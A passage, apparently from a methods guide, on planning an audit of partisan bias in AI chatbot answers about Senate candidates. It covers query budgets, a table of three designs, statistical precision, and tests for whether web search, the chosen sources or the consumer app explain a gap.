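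Half of these answers would have to come through the consumer app, which is slow. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services or looking like a bot. At that rate, an auditor could collect at most 1,200 answers a day.

| Design | Total answers | Through the app | Days for the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 versions, five repeats | 108,000 | 54,000 | 45 |
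| All 12 versions, one repeat | 21,600 | 10,800 | 9 |
| One repeat, stated askers only for cross-party pairs | 16,800 | 8,400 | 7 |

The first design costs too much and takes so long that the service would probably change before it finished. One answer per prompt is enough here, since repeats add little to a claim about parties. The third design saves more by running same-party pairs only without a stated asker, because any bonus for the asker's party would apply to both figures and cancel out. It uses 14,400 answers for the cross-party pairs (60 places × 20 templates × 12 versions) and 2,400 for the same-party pairs (30 places × 20 templates × 4 versions).

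A single repeat also gives more precision than it seems to, because every version uses the same senators and templates, so stable differences between senators cancel out when the auditor compares versions. If only the random variation from the earlier budget example remained, the auditor could reliably detect a difference of about 0.11 points between the gap for Democratic askers and the gap for Republican askers in one combination of route and search setting, or about 0.06 points averaged over all four combinations. The smallest detectable differences would in practice be somewhat larger, because the asker will affect answers for some senators and templates more than others.

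Suppose the gap is 0.05 without search and 0.20 with it, through both the API and the app. Search adds 0.15, so the auditor should examine the search terms and cited sites for each senator. To test whether the sources or the model's use of them caused the increase, the auditor can turn search off and paste into the prompt the same number of articles about each senator, chosen by a fixed rule from outlets that cover both. If the gap returns to 0.05, the choice of sources was probably the cause. If the gap instead appears only in the app, with search on or off, the more likely causes are the app's instructions, its filters or a different version of the model, and an outside auditor may be unable to tell which.

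Some versions of an audit may be impossible to run as planned. Wang and colleagues could not turn off Gemini's search, so they used the prompt to tell it not to search. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated use of its app. Large product audits are still possible. For its site *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, Voting Monitor questions consumer AI products about the races every day and has collected 274,931 answers.
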